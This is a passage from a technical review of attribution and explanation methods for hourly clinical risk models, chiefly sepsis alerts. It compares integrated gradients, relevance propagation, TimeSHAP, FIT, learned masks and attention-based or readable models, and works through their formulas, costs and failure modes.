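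That simpler statistic was an odds ratio, which measures how strongly a result is associated with death across all patients. It does not use the neural network, yet it scored 52% in the main comparison, within the margin of error of the best method. The reviewers' approval is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. The researchers also used one model to trigger the alerts and another to explain them, and Hardt and colleagues warn that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts.

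By design, this reference gives an attribution of exactly zero to any feature that was already abnormal before the last visit and hasn't changed since. This helps a doctor who has been following the patient all day, but a nurse starting a night shift would get a list that leaves out the main problem.

A newer approach explains the difference between two consecutive scores. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, describe it for data centres, where software scores equipment for signs of failure. They observe that a score of 0.80 may mean a rapidly worsening problem, a stable one that engineers are already investigating, or a recovery from something higher. The method, SWING, comes from an earlier paper, Delta-XAI. It runs integrated gradients from a "near" and a "far" reference for each of the two overlapping time windows, lines up the results by clock time, and subtracts:

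change = ½(A_now,far + A_now,near) − ½(A_before,far + A_before,near)

The attributions add up approximately to the change in the score. In Rajkumar and colleagues' version, each explanation required 260 gradients (four paths of 65) and took about 63 milliseconds on a graphics processor. They cut the average to 10 milliseconds by recomputing only when the score moved unexpectedly and otherwise showing an older explanation. A hospital that scores patients hourly would gain little from this, since explaining 1,000 patients at 63 milliseconds each would take about a minute.

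It is doubtful that SWING is more faithful. Rajkumar and colleagues compared five methods by changing features and measuring the effect on the difference between scores, and the results did not support the claim that SWING is better. They used 50 cases from simulated temperature sensors, so SWING's performance on patients is unknown.

### Relevance propagation in the Lauritsen model

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the model's output among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. It doesn't use a path between two inputs. Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, used this approach in an early-warning model for sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury.

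The model was trained on 163,050 Danish hospital admissions, 2.44% of which involved sepsis. Its inputs were hourly averages of 27 laboratory measurements and six vital signs over the past 24 hours. For sepsis, its AUC was 0.92 at onset and 0.80 a day earlier. The area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects the share of alerts that are true at different thresholds, was 0.43 at onset and 0.08 a day earlier.

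The model is a temporal convolutional network, which slides a small set of weights along the record instead of updating a memory hour by hour as a GRU does. At each hour, a first-layer filter computes a weighted sum over four consecutive hours, none of them later than that hour. Higher layers combine sums that lie further apart in time, so the network can cover 31 hours, more than the 24 it receives. It then averages over the hours and converts the result into a probability.

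To explain a score, LRP works backwards. If neuron j has relevance R_j, the basic rule gives neuron i in the layer below

R_{i←j} = (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) × R_j

where a is a neuron's activation and w is the weight of its connection to j. Each neuron's share is thus proportional to what it contributed to j's sum. Suppose R_j is 0.6 and two neurons contributed +1.0 and −0.2. The sum is 0.8, so the neurons get 0.75 and −0.15, which together make 0.6 again. This conservation holds at every layer.

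The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With +1.00 and −0.99, the sum is 0.01, and the same 0.6 is split into +60 and −59.4. Lauritsen and colleagues chose a rule that counts only positive weights, mainly to get simpler explanations. In the first example, this rule would give 0.6 and 0. The rule comes from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that approximates each neuron's calculation with a straight line around a chosen point. Different points lead to different rules, and the zero point gives the basic rule above.

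At the input layer they used another rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, w². This final step does not use the patient's own values, so two measurements with equal weights get equal shares even if one is normal and the other is dangerous. The values still affect the result indirectly, because they determine which neurons higher up received relevance.

The method produces a grid of 24 hours by 33 measurements, and the cells add up to the network's raw output, before conversion to a probability. When a patient's raw output is positive, no cell is negative, so the grid can show what counted towards sepsis but not what counted against it, such as a normal temperature.

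For one patient with a risk score of 76.2%, the features with the highest relevance were fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin (a blood protein). The relevance of breathing and pulse rose as the prediction time approached, although neither rate itself seemed to rise. Lauritsen and colleagues conclude that the model gives more weight to recent values. A nurse who saw the relevance rise on the screen could easily mistake it for a sign that the patient was deteriorating.

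LRP's main attraction is that it needs only one forward and one backward pass. Its main theoretical weakness is that its attributions depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give identical outputs for every input but receive different LRP attributions. Integrated gradients would give both networks the same attributions, because it uses only gradients of the overall function. With LRP, two hospitals could in principle use models that always produce the same score and still get different lists of the features behind it.

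Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero reference and basic LRP give identical numbers if a network has no additive constants and its only nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero. This is because doubling all the inputs to such a network doubles the output, and the gradient is the same everywhere between zero and the patient's values. Lauritsen and colleagues say that their network met these conditions, but their positive-only rule gives different results. DeepAISE doesn't meet them because its gates use curved functions.

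Specialists in emergency medicine judged the Danish explanations by inspecting them. The developers had also discussed results with clinicians throughout the project to make sure the models learned some relationships already established in medicine. The lists therefore agreed with medical knowledge partly because of how the team built the model.

### Shapley values

Removing features one at a time to measure what each contributes can give credits that don't add up to the model's output. For example, in the model f = x₁ × x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a reference of 0, removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each input therefore gets a credit of 1, and the credits total 2 although the output is 1.

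The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, adds the features in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. If x₁ comes first, the output stays at 0, and then x₂ raises it to 1. In the opposite order, x₁ makes the whole difference. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 0.5. For n features, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

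The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the patient's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley values and integrated gradients both add up to the difference between the patient's score and the reference score, but they can divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a reference of 0 for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the path from the reference. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Since the two methods can give different answers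 for a model this simple, a difference between two feature lists for a 65-feature model does not prove that either is faulty.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values doubles with every added feature. With 65 features there are about 37 billion billion subsets, so software has to estimate the values. KernelSHAP, the standard tool, samples subsets at random, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. It gives the most weight to subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the features, since these come closest to showing the effect of one feature alone or of its absence.

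KernelSHAP mixes the patient's values with reference values in each run, so, like masking, it can create impossible patients, such as one whose systolic blood pressure has been replaced by an average value lower than their mean pressure. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this distorts attributions.

### TimeSHAP

Ordinarily, KernelSHAP explains a recurrent model's score by changing the current hour's values but not the model's memory of earlier hours, so it attributes the whole score to the current hour. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) extends KernelSHAP to the whole sequence. It can replace values with their averages for one feature at every time step, every feature at one time step, or one feature at one time step. It only needs to run the model, so it works with any architecture.

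One test of the method used a GRU that detects bank fraud. In one account history with a score of 0.84, the current transaction contributed 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score, so an explanation limited to that event would have missed more than half.

A long sequence has too many combinations of time steps to try, so TimeSHAP prunes the older steps. Starting from the most recent step, it splits the sequence into a recent part and an older part and treats each part as one player in the Shapley calculation. Two players have only four combinations, so TimeSHAP can compute their Shapley values exactly. It moves the split backwards until the older part's contribution falls below a threshold, then treats everything before that point as one block.

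Pruning with a threshold of 0.025 cut the median fraud sequence from about 139 events to 14. The software sampled up to 32,000 combinations per explanation, which was enough for an exact result in 10% of sequences before pruning and 58% after.

The remaining sequences still needed random sampling, which was noisy. Over ten runs on the same data, the standard deviation of an attribution was 1.71 times its average before pruning and 0.98 times afterwards. Even after pruning, this much variation could easily change the order of a feature list between runs for the same patient and model.

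Single cells are harder again, since 60 time steps with 10 features already make 600 of them. TimeSHAP first finds the most important features and time steps, then forms groups:

- Each cell where an important feature meets an important time step stands alone.
- The other cells of each important time step form one group per time step.
- The other cells of each important feature form one group per feature.
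- The pruned old time steps form one group, and everything left over forms another.

Three important features and two important time steps give 6 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 13 groups instead of 600 cells, few enough to evaluate all 8,192 combinations.

Both shortcuts can hide large effects that cancel out. Bento and colleagues prune a block when its total contribution is small, but a total near zero may be the sum of a large positive and a large negative effect. If a patient's blood pressure fell sharply overnight and a treatment then raised it again, the two effects on the score could cancel, and both could be pruned. Grouping cells has the same weakness. A feature that raised the score at one hour and lowered it at another may look unimportant overall, and its individual cells would then never be examined.

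Hospital researchers have since adapted these methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition (2024)* extends TimeSHAP to intensive-care models that issue a score at every time step, and explains each score using the data up to that point. *Explainable deep learning for early sepsis detection from ICU time-series data* applies SHAP to a temporal convolutional sepsis model. It labels each feature with its time relative to the prediction, such as t−1 or t−9, so the same measurement can appear several times.

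*Causal-Transformer with Adaptive Mutation-Locking for Early Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury* (Nie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies TimeSHAP to a model trained on intensive-care records and shows the results for one patient, who had a risk score of 0.90 and did develop kidney injury. Pruning suggested that data from before the last ten hours had little effect on the score. Creatinine and carbon dioxide contributed most seven hours before the prediction, and breathing rate and urine output contributed most three hours before it. The developers interpreted this as failing kidneys followed by faster breathing to compensate for acid in the blood.

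The same hours stood out in a matrix that the model computes internally, and Nie and colleagues say that this match "rigorously proves" their claim to transparency. One patient cannot prove that, especially one the developers chose as a representative success. Creatinine and urine output are also part of the definition of acute kidney injury, so any accurate model would probably use them. The example does show what TimeSHAP can add to an ordinary feature list, since "creatinine, seven hours ago" gives staff a particular result to look up.

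### Feature Importance in Time

Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced Feature Importance in Time (FIT) in 2020. It asks how much of this hour's change in the prediction a feature's new value would explain on its own. FIT measures changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For two risk scores p and q, it is

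KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The importance of a set of features S at hour t is the difference between two such divergences:

I(S, t) = KL(p(y | X_{1:t}) ‖ p(y | X_{1:t−1})) − KL(p(y | X_{1:t}) ‖ p(y | X_{1:t−1}, x_{S,t}))

The first term compares the current prediction with the prediction from the record up to the previous hour, which measures how much all the new data shifted the prediction. The second term compares the current prediction with one that uses the old record and only the new values of S, which measures the shift that S does not explain. To compute this partial prediction, the software uses a separate generative model, trained on patient records, to fill in plausible current values for the other features many times, then averages the resulting predictions.

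Suppose a patient's score rises from 0.10 to 0.40 in an hour. The whole shift is KL(0.40 ‖ 0.10) = 0.311. If the new breathing rate alone would have brought the score to 0.30, the unexplained part is 0.023 and breathing rate's importance is 0.289. If the new lactate result alone would have brought it to only 0.12, the unexplained part is 0.252 and lactate's importance is 0.059.

FIT's reference input is a forecast of the patient's current values, which is more realistic than a population average. Making this forecast requires a second model, the generator. If the generator forecasts poorly, the importance values will be wrong even if the risk model is simple and its outputs are known exactly. The software also has to draw samples and run the risk model again for each feature at each hour.

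FIT's importance values have no sign, because the divergence is positive whether the risk score rises or falls. A more serious drawback for alerts is that FIT explains only new changes. If a score has stayed at 0.60 all day, the whole shift is zero and no feature can have a positive importance, even though the nurse may well be looking at an alert. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications and Potential Solutions*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) found that FIT's values jumped abruptly between time steps. They suspect that the method exaggerates brief changes at the expense of gradual ones. WinIT, a later extension, adds up a feature's importance over a window of time.

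### Learned masks

Learned masks turn the question around and look for the smallest part of the record that would be enough to reproduce the prediction. Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar published in 2021, gives each cell a number m between 0 and 1. A cell with m = 1 keeps its value. At m = 0, the software replaces it with a blurred version, such as the feature's average over neighbouring hours, and in between it mixes the two. It then adjusts all the numbers together to minimise

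error(F(x), F(x̃)) + λ_a × size(m) + λ_c × Σ_t Σ_d |m_{t+1,d} − m_{t,d}|

Here x̃ is the partly blurred record. The error term keeps the prediction close to the original. The size term penalises masks that keep more cells than a target share, say 10%. The last term, the smoothness penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring hours for every feature. λ_a and λ_c weight the two penalties.

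The masks (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) each keep three of six hourly breathing-rate values, but the smoothness penalty is 5 for the first and 1 for the second. The software will select the second mask, which keeps a continuous block, unless the first reproduces the prediction much better.

Yadav and Subbian favour learned masks for intensive care partly because the results change smoothly over time, as a patient's condition usually does. But the method penalises abrupt changes, so the explanation would be smooth even if the model reacted to a single laboratory value at a single hour. A smooth explanation is therefore not evidence that the model follows gradual trends.

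When Dynamask blurs a feature by replacing each value with its local average, it may give no importance to a steady value that is keeping the score high. A heart rate that has been 130 all day has a local average of 130, so blurring does not change it.

ExtremalMask, which Enguehard introduced in 2023, learns the replacement values as well. A second neural network proposes them from the whole record, and the objective becomes

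error(F(x), F(x̃)) + λ₁ × size(m) + λ₂ × size(replacements)

The penalty on the replacements keeps them near zero unless there is a good reason for another value. Without it, the second network could copy the patient's record, and the mask could be empty. Learning the replacements removes the dependence on neighbouring hours, but the reference input then comes from a trained network, so nobody can state in a sentence what the patient is being compared with.

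Both methods run an optimisation for the records they explain, which takes far longer than computing a few hundred gradients. Jang and colleagues left training-based methods out of their speed comparison for this reason. The masks also don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score, and in Jang and colleagues' tests ExtremalMask tended to give no importance to features that lowered it.

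How well learned masks perform depends heavily on the test. When Jang and colleagues removed 20% of the cells at once, removing the cells ExtremalMask chose changed more of the model's predictions than removing the cells integrated gradients chose. When they removed 50 cells one after another and added up the changes, integrated gradients scored highest at 0.342, followed by ExtremalMask at 0.204, Dynamask at 0.052 and FIT at 0.015.

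Jang and colleagues explain the reversal as effects cancelling out. If a method correctly ranks both a feature that raised the score by 0.2 and one that lowered it by 0.2, removing both leaves the score unchanged, and the method looks bad. In a further test, they removed 10% of the cells in order of their signed attributions, so that the effects all changed the score in the same direction. The model then kept its prediction in 85.5% of cases with integrated gradients and 93.0% with ExtremalMask (lower is better). Jang and colleagues were promoting their own variant of integrated gradients, but the signed comparison supports their point because it uses the older kind of test on which learned masks had looked strongest.

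### Reference, cost and output compared

The table below shows the computation needed to explain one score. Any counts of gradients or model runs come from the tests described above and would change with the model and the settings.

| Method | Reference input | Cost | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Zero, which is the average in standardised data | One gradient | Signed number per feature; no fixed total |
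| Integrated gradients | Any chosen input, usually zero | 20 to 300 gradients, sometimes up to 1,000 | Signed number per cell; adds up to the difference from the reference score |
| Temporal integrated gradients | The patient's own last values before a chosen time | As for integrated gradients | Signed number per cell; explains a change since that time |
| TIMING | Zero in random blocks of time, real values elsewhere | As for integrated gradients | Signed number per cell; no fixed total |
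| SWING | Near and far references for two consecutive windows | 260 gradients | Signed number per cell; adds up to the change between two scores |
| Relevance propagation (Lauritsen's rules) | None chosen by the user | One forward and one backward pass | Non-negative number per cell; adds up to the raw output |
| TimeSHAP | Average values | Up to 32,000 model runs | Signed number per feature, time step or group of cells; adds up to the difference from the reference score |
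| FIT | Generated forecast of the current values | A trained generator, plus repeated model runs for each feature | Unsigned importance per feature and hour |
| Dynamask | The feature's average over nearby hours | A separate optimisation | Number from 0 to 1 per cell |
| ExtremalMask | Values proposed by a second network | An optimisation that also trains the second network | Number from 0 to 1 per cell |

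## Sepsis models built to be readable

Every method in the previous section takes a finished model and works out which features mattered. The alternative is to restrict the model's form so that calculating the score also gives each feature's contribution. The weighted sum in AISE worked this way. Later developers have also tried to match the accuracy of deep learning, using either attention networks, which calculate a weight for each hour or measurement, or simple classifiers with elaborately constructed features.

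### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation is wrong for 10% of patients, staff can't tell which ones.

An explanation can predict a model's output well while relying on different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin points out that COMPAS might not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race.

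This argument is strongest against explanations that only approximate the risk model. Integrated gradients calculates a property of the model itself, so its list of features can be accurate and still leave a lot out. Rudin separately objects to such omissions. In her example from image recognition, the highlighted pixels for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost the same, because they show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

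She also points out that staff often know something that isn't in the database, and that with a readable model they can check whether the score already takes it into account.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

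Hospital results are less clear. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) predicted heart failure with an AUC of 0.790 using logistic regression (a weighted sum) and 0.871 using a recurrent network. But the logistic regression received only counts of each patient's medical codes, not their order. Better features might have narrowed the gap, though that would have moved the difficulty from the model into the features.

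Extra features do not always help. In *DeepSOFA*, Shickel, Loftus and colleagues (2019) gave logistic regression and a random forest 84 summaries of patients' measurements, such as minimums and averages, to predict death in hospital. Both did worse than the ordinary SOFA score.

### How RETAIN calculates a contribution

RETAIN is an attempt to keep the accuracy of a recurrent network and make its last step readable. It was designed for records of clinic visits, but the same steps would work for hours in intensive care:

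1. The model multiplies the features of visit j, written x_j, by a matrix W to get a shorter list of numbers, v_j = W x_j.
2. One recurrent network processes the visits from the latest to the earliest and calculates a positive weight α_j for each. The weights add up to 1.
3. A second recurrent network calculates a list β_j for each visit, with one number between −1 and 1 for every entry of v_j.
4. The model adds up the weighted visits: c = Σ_j α_j β_j ⊙ v_j.
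5. The risk score is σ(uᵀc + b), where u and b come from training.

Because the last two steps are a weighted sum followed by σ, the sum splits exactly into one term per feature and visit. The contribution of feature k at visit j is

ω_{j,k} = α_j × uᵀ(β_j ⊙ W_k) × x_{j,k}

where W_k is the column of W that belongs to feature k. Suppose u is (2, 1) and the column for heart valve disease is (1, 0.5). At the latest visit, α is 0.5, β is (0.8, −0.2), and the diagnosis is present, so x is 1. Its contribution is 0.5 × (2 × 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75. If b and all the contributions add up to −1, the risk score is 27%. Without the 0.75, it would be 15%.

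The second figure assumes that the attention weights stay the same. If the diagnosis were missing, both recurrent networks would calculate new weights, and the score could change by more or less. RETAIN's contribution is gradient times input, the formula behind DeepAISE's relevance scores, applied to the sum inside σ with the attention weights held fixed. It shows how heavily each feature counted, but nobody can read the two networks to find out why they produced those weights.

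RETAIN's AUC for predicting heart failure was 0.871, the same as the plain recurrent network's. For one patient, old skin problems contributed little to the predicted risk, while recent heart conditions contributed a lot. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the patient's visits, the predicted risk fell from 25% to 9%, so the model was using the order.

### MGP-AttTCN and DeepSOFA

The sepsis model in *MGP-AttTCN* (Rosnati and Fortuin, 2021) first fills the gaps between irregular measurements with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits curves to scattered readings and estimates the curves' uncertainty. It sets the correlation between readings at times t_i and t_j to exp(−|t_i − t_j|/λ). Training produced one λ of about two hours, mainly for vital signs, and another of about 64 hours, mainly for laboratory results. Readings four hours apart therefore have a correlation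 of 0.14 on the short scale and 0.94 on the long one. The process also learns how features vary together, so it can estimate a missing test from other measurements.

Two temporal convolutional networks then calculate weights for the hours (α) and the features (β). Each hourly value y contributes α × β × y. The model adds up one total for sepsis and another against it, then converts the two totals into a probability. Unlike RETAIN, it applies the weights directly to the measurements, without the matrix W.

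The clinician gets a heat map of features and hours, in which yellow cells raised the probability of sepsis and blue cells lowered it. In one patient, a fast heart rate raised it and a short prothrombin time (a measure of how quickly blood clots) lowered it. Rosnati and Fortuin report that a clinician found this plausible. But the Gaussian process had estimated those low prothrombin values from other features. Nobody had measured them, so a nurse would not find them in the record.

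Five hours before onset, the model's AUC was 0.660. An earlier model with a Gaussian process but no attention scored 0.635, and the researchers' own version of InSight, a commercial sepsis model, scored 0.490.

DeepSOFA predicts death in hospital, not sepsis, but it updates its score every hour, like a sepsis alert system. It uses the SOFA measurements and blood oxygen saturation. When Shickel and colleagues trained it on the Boston patients in MIMIC-III and tested it on patients in Florida, its AUC was 0.90. Predictions based on hourly SOFA scores had an AUC of 0.85, and those based on the published death rate for each SOFA score had an AUC of 0.79.

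DeepSOFA assigns attention weights only to hours. For each prediction, the display shades the earlier hours by weight, and staff have to work out what happened in the darkest one. In a patient who survived, the weight was concentrated on the fifth hour. Shickel and colleagues noticed that creatinine had fallen and urine output and consciousness had improved, and inferred that these changes drove the prediction, though the model had not calculated a contribution for any of them.

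The weights also apply to the network's memory at each hour, which contains information from all earlier hours. A high weight on the fifth hour may therefore reflect something that happened in the second. Rosnati and Fortuin raise this objection to an earlier attention model of the same kind.

### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights identify the inputs responsible for a prediction. They used text classifiers, including two trained on MIMIC-III discharge summaries, one to detect diabetes and one to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

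Agreement with gradients was modest, averaging 0.38 to 0.47 for diabetes and about 0.42 for anaemia on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.81. They suspect that recurrent networks mix information from the whole text into every position, so the weight on one word does not reflect that word alone.

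Shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the prediction. The researchers also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01, and frequently found them. In a negative film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the score. Patients the model classified as diabetic were an exception, probably because a few words determined the prediction.

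Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search detached the weights from the network that calculates them and altered them separately for each text. The existence of other possible weights, they added, doesn't make the original ones false. They proposed several stricter tests:

- They fixed all weights to be equal. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles. Where attention isn't needed, they argue, it can't serve as an explanation.
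- They gave the weights to a simpler network that processed words one at a time. For diabetes, its F1 was 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore carried real information about which words mattered.
- They trained complete new models to make the same predictions with different attention. For diabetes, one such model matched the original F1 of 0.775 with clearly different weights. Weights from a more extreme version were poor guides for the simpler network, with an F1 of 0.503, although for anaemia they worked as well as the originals.

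MGP-AttTCN does badly on the first of these standards. Removing the hourly weights α did not significantly change its accuracy on the researchers' own sepsis labels, so the hours highlighted on its heat map may be a poor guide to which hours its predictions depended on.

The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation is. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept a plausible explanation even if others are possible, but they warn against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. The alternative attention weights they trained are the most troubling result for a sepsis alert, because they show that attention, like relevance propagation, can give different reasons for nearly identical scores.

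Removing heavily weighted inputs gives mixed evidence on whether attention weights show which inputs matter. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest attention weight to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing a random one. The results were "tentatively positive", but in many cases neither change altered the decision. *CVTA* (2026), a paper on a model for irregular time series, reports that errors rose substantially when the researchers removed the three variables with the most attention.

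*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to explain predictions when attribution methods designed for it exist. Recent tests on clinical data give some support to that objection. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) replaced the measurements each method ranked highest and recorded how far the predictions moved. Across four network designs, attention scored between 0.016 and 0.053, integrated gradients between 0.049 and 0.067, and random choices at most 0.007. Attention scored slightly higher than integrated gradients on one design and much lower on two.

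Attention works better when combined with gradients. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that attention weighted by its gradients beat integrated gradients in four of six comparisons and ran about 15 times faster. But this weighting, like integrated gradients, is calculated post hoc, so the explanation is no longer built into the model.

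### The Lemaire framework

*Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (Lemaire, Mellouli and Jaquet, 2026) focuses on constructing features instead of using deep learning. Its software turns hourly values of 34 variables into 1,000 summaries, such as the lowest temperature during the hours when the patient's haematocrit was 29.5 or less. It discards uninformative summaries, with a penalty for complicated ones, then selects 98 and gives each a weight between 0 and 1.

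A naive Bayes classifier combines them. For each feature, it compares how common the patient's value is among septic and non-septic patients:

odds of sepsis = starting odds × Π_j [P(x_j | sepsis) / P(x_j | no sepsis)]^{w_j}

If a value is three times as common in septic patients as in other patients and its weight is 0.5, it multiplies the odds of sepsis by √3, or 1.73. Starting from even odds, one such feature gives a probability of 63% and two give 75%. This multiplication assumes that the features are independent within the septic and non-septic groups. Overlapping features would count the same evidence twice, so the software searches for a subset with little overlap.

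Anyone can check each factor, but the features are harder to interpret. The most important one is "Min(EtCO2) where Calcium > 8.075", the lowest carbon dioxide level in exhaled breath during the hours when blood calcium was above 8.075. A nurse can understand this definition without knowing why calcium should matter. Lemaire and colleagues call the features easy to understand but say that the clinical interpretation of some still needs validation. Since 98 factors are too many to show, the software ranks them by Shapley values, as it might for a black-box model.

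The readable form makes strange behaviour easier to spot. The researchers looked for changes to a patient's data that would turn a positive prediction negative, and for one patient they lowered the predicted probability of sepsis from 99.98% to 47%. The changes included lowering the minimum temperature from 37.6 to 31.3°C, lowering the minimum blood pH from 7.40 to 7.27, and raising the median oxygen fraction from 40% to 101%. An oxygen fraction of 101% is impossible, and the other two changes describe a patient with severe hypothermia and acidic blood. A doctor would see that the model had not learned what a healthier patient looks like.

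### Why an AUC of 0.983 is hard to compare

Lemaire and colleagues tested their model on 3,940 MIMIC-III patients and report an AUC of 0.983, against 0.945 for an LSTM, a recurrent network similar to a GRU. A separate table gives 0.971 for a model with the same 98 variables. The LSTM received the 34 original variables, while the other models used features selected from the 1,000 constructed ones. With those features, two kinds of boosted decision trees reached 0.985 and an ordinary neural network reached 0.934. This supports Rudin's view that a simple classifier can match complex ones when the features are good. It is weaker evidence against deep learning, since the LSTM was trained on only a few thousand short records.

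The task also differs from hourly alerting. About half the patients had sepsis, and the researchers used a 12-hour window around the time of onset, which ward staff can't know in advance. They discuss predictions one, three and six hours ahead but do not say which produced the 0.983. If the model used any of the hours after onset, it was partly recognising sepsis that had already begun.

Three models tested on the same Boston database show how much the set-up matters:

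| Model | Patients with sepsis | Task | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAISE | 5.6% | A new score every hour, four hours ahead | 0.87 |
| MGP-AttTCN | 36% before exclusions | Records ending five hours before onset; non-septic stays cut to matching lengths | 0.66 |
| Lemaire framework | About 50% | One window per patient, placed around onset | 0.983 |

Rosnati and Fortuin matched the lengths because patients without sepsis usually stay longer and look healthy near discharge, which makes them easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. They also counted unmeasured SOFA components as normal, which added patients whose sepsis was harder to predict. Their AUC may therefore be low more because the test was harder than because the model was worse.

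The balanced cohort also makes false alerts seem less common than they would be in practice. The 98-variable model classified 90% of test patients correctly. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, and 2% of windows were positive as in the earlier worked example, only about 16% of its alerts would be true.

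## From hourly attributions to a list on the screen

An attribution method can produce 1,560 numbers for a single risk score from a 24-hour record with 65 features, but a screen has room for perhaps five lines. Designers must decide how to add up the hours, which features to merge, what to rank by and how to treat old results. Each decision can reorder the list even if the patient and the model stay the same.

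### Adding up hours and merging features

The simplest approach is to add up each feature's attributions over time. If heart rate contributed 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09 in the last four hours, its total is 0.19. With a method such as integrated gradients, the totals for all features add up to the difference between the risk score and the reference score.

Opposite effects cancel in such a sum, as they do in TimeSHAP's groups of cells. If a low blood pressure at 3 a.m. raised the score by 0.10 and a good reading at 9 a.m. lowered it by 0.10, blood pressure drops off the list. Adding absolute values instead would give 0.20 and keep it there, but the totals would no longer match the score, and staff could not tell whether the feature had raised or lowered it.

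*DynSurvX* (2026), a method for survival models that update their predictions, calculates one Shapley value for a feature's whole course, then splits the course into intervals and calculates a value for each. A display built this way could show that blood pressure raised the score overnight and lowered it in the morning. *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction* instead separates the contribution of a feature's value from the contribution of its position in time.

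Related features need merging too, because developers often derive several from one measurement. For each of 34 vital signs and laboratory results, COMPOSER, the successor to DeepAISE, uses the latest value, its trend, its average over the previous 72 hours and the time since it was last measured (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). The model in *Intelligent Prediction Platform for Sepsis Risk Based on Real-Time Dynamic Temporal Features* uses the mean, standard deviation and final value of each vital sign over three hours. Without merging, heart rate could fill three of the five lines, or its credit could be split so finely that none of its features made the list.

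Merging related features before calculating Shapley values can give different results from merging them afterwards. Suppose a score rises by 0.30 only if heart rate, its trend and lactate are all abnormal. If the three are treated separately, each gets 0.10, so heart rate and its trend together get 0.20 and lactate gets 0.10. If heart rate and its trend are treated as one feature from the start, that feature and lactate get 0.15 each. Merging afterwards therefore favours measurements from which the developers happened to derive more features. ShaTS, an industrial method that Rajkumar and colleagues mention, fixes the groups of sensors and time steps in advance.

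The time since a test was last done should probably keep its own line. If the software merged it with the result, "lactate" could top the list for a patient whose lactate was normal, because the ordering of the test had affected the risk score.

### Ranking by level or by change

Suppose a patient's risk score rises from 0.30 to 0.62 in an hour, and the reference input has a score of 0.05. Three features account for the whole difference:

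| Feature | Contribution at 10:00 | Contribution at 11:00 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent surgery | 0.18 | 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Heart rate | 0.05 | 0.19 | +0.14 |
| Respiratory rate | 0.02 | 0.17 | +0.15 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.57 | +0.32 |
| Risk score (total plus 0.05) | 0.30 | 0.62 | +0.32 |

Ranking the features by level at 11:00 puts surgery first, then heart rate, then respiratory rate. This list shows why the patient's score is higher than the reference patient's. Ranking them by change since 10:00 reverses the order and shows why the score has risen over that hour.

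The level ranking was the same at 10:00. A nurse who saw only the feature names would see identical lists at both hours, although the score had doubled.

Surgery's contribution rose by 0.03 even though the operation itself had not changed. The model may assign a higher risk to a fast heart rate after surgery than to either alone, and the method then attributes part of the joint effect to surgery. A change list can therefore include features whose values have stayed the same.

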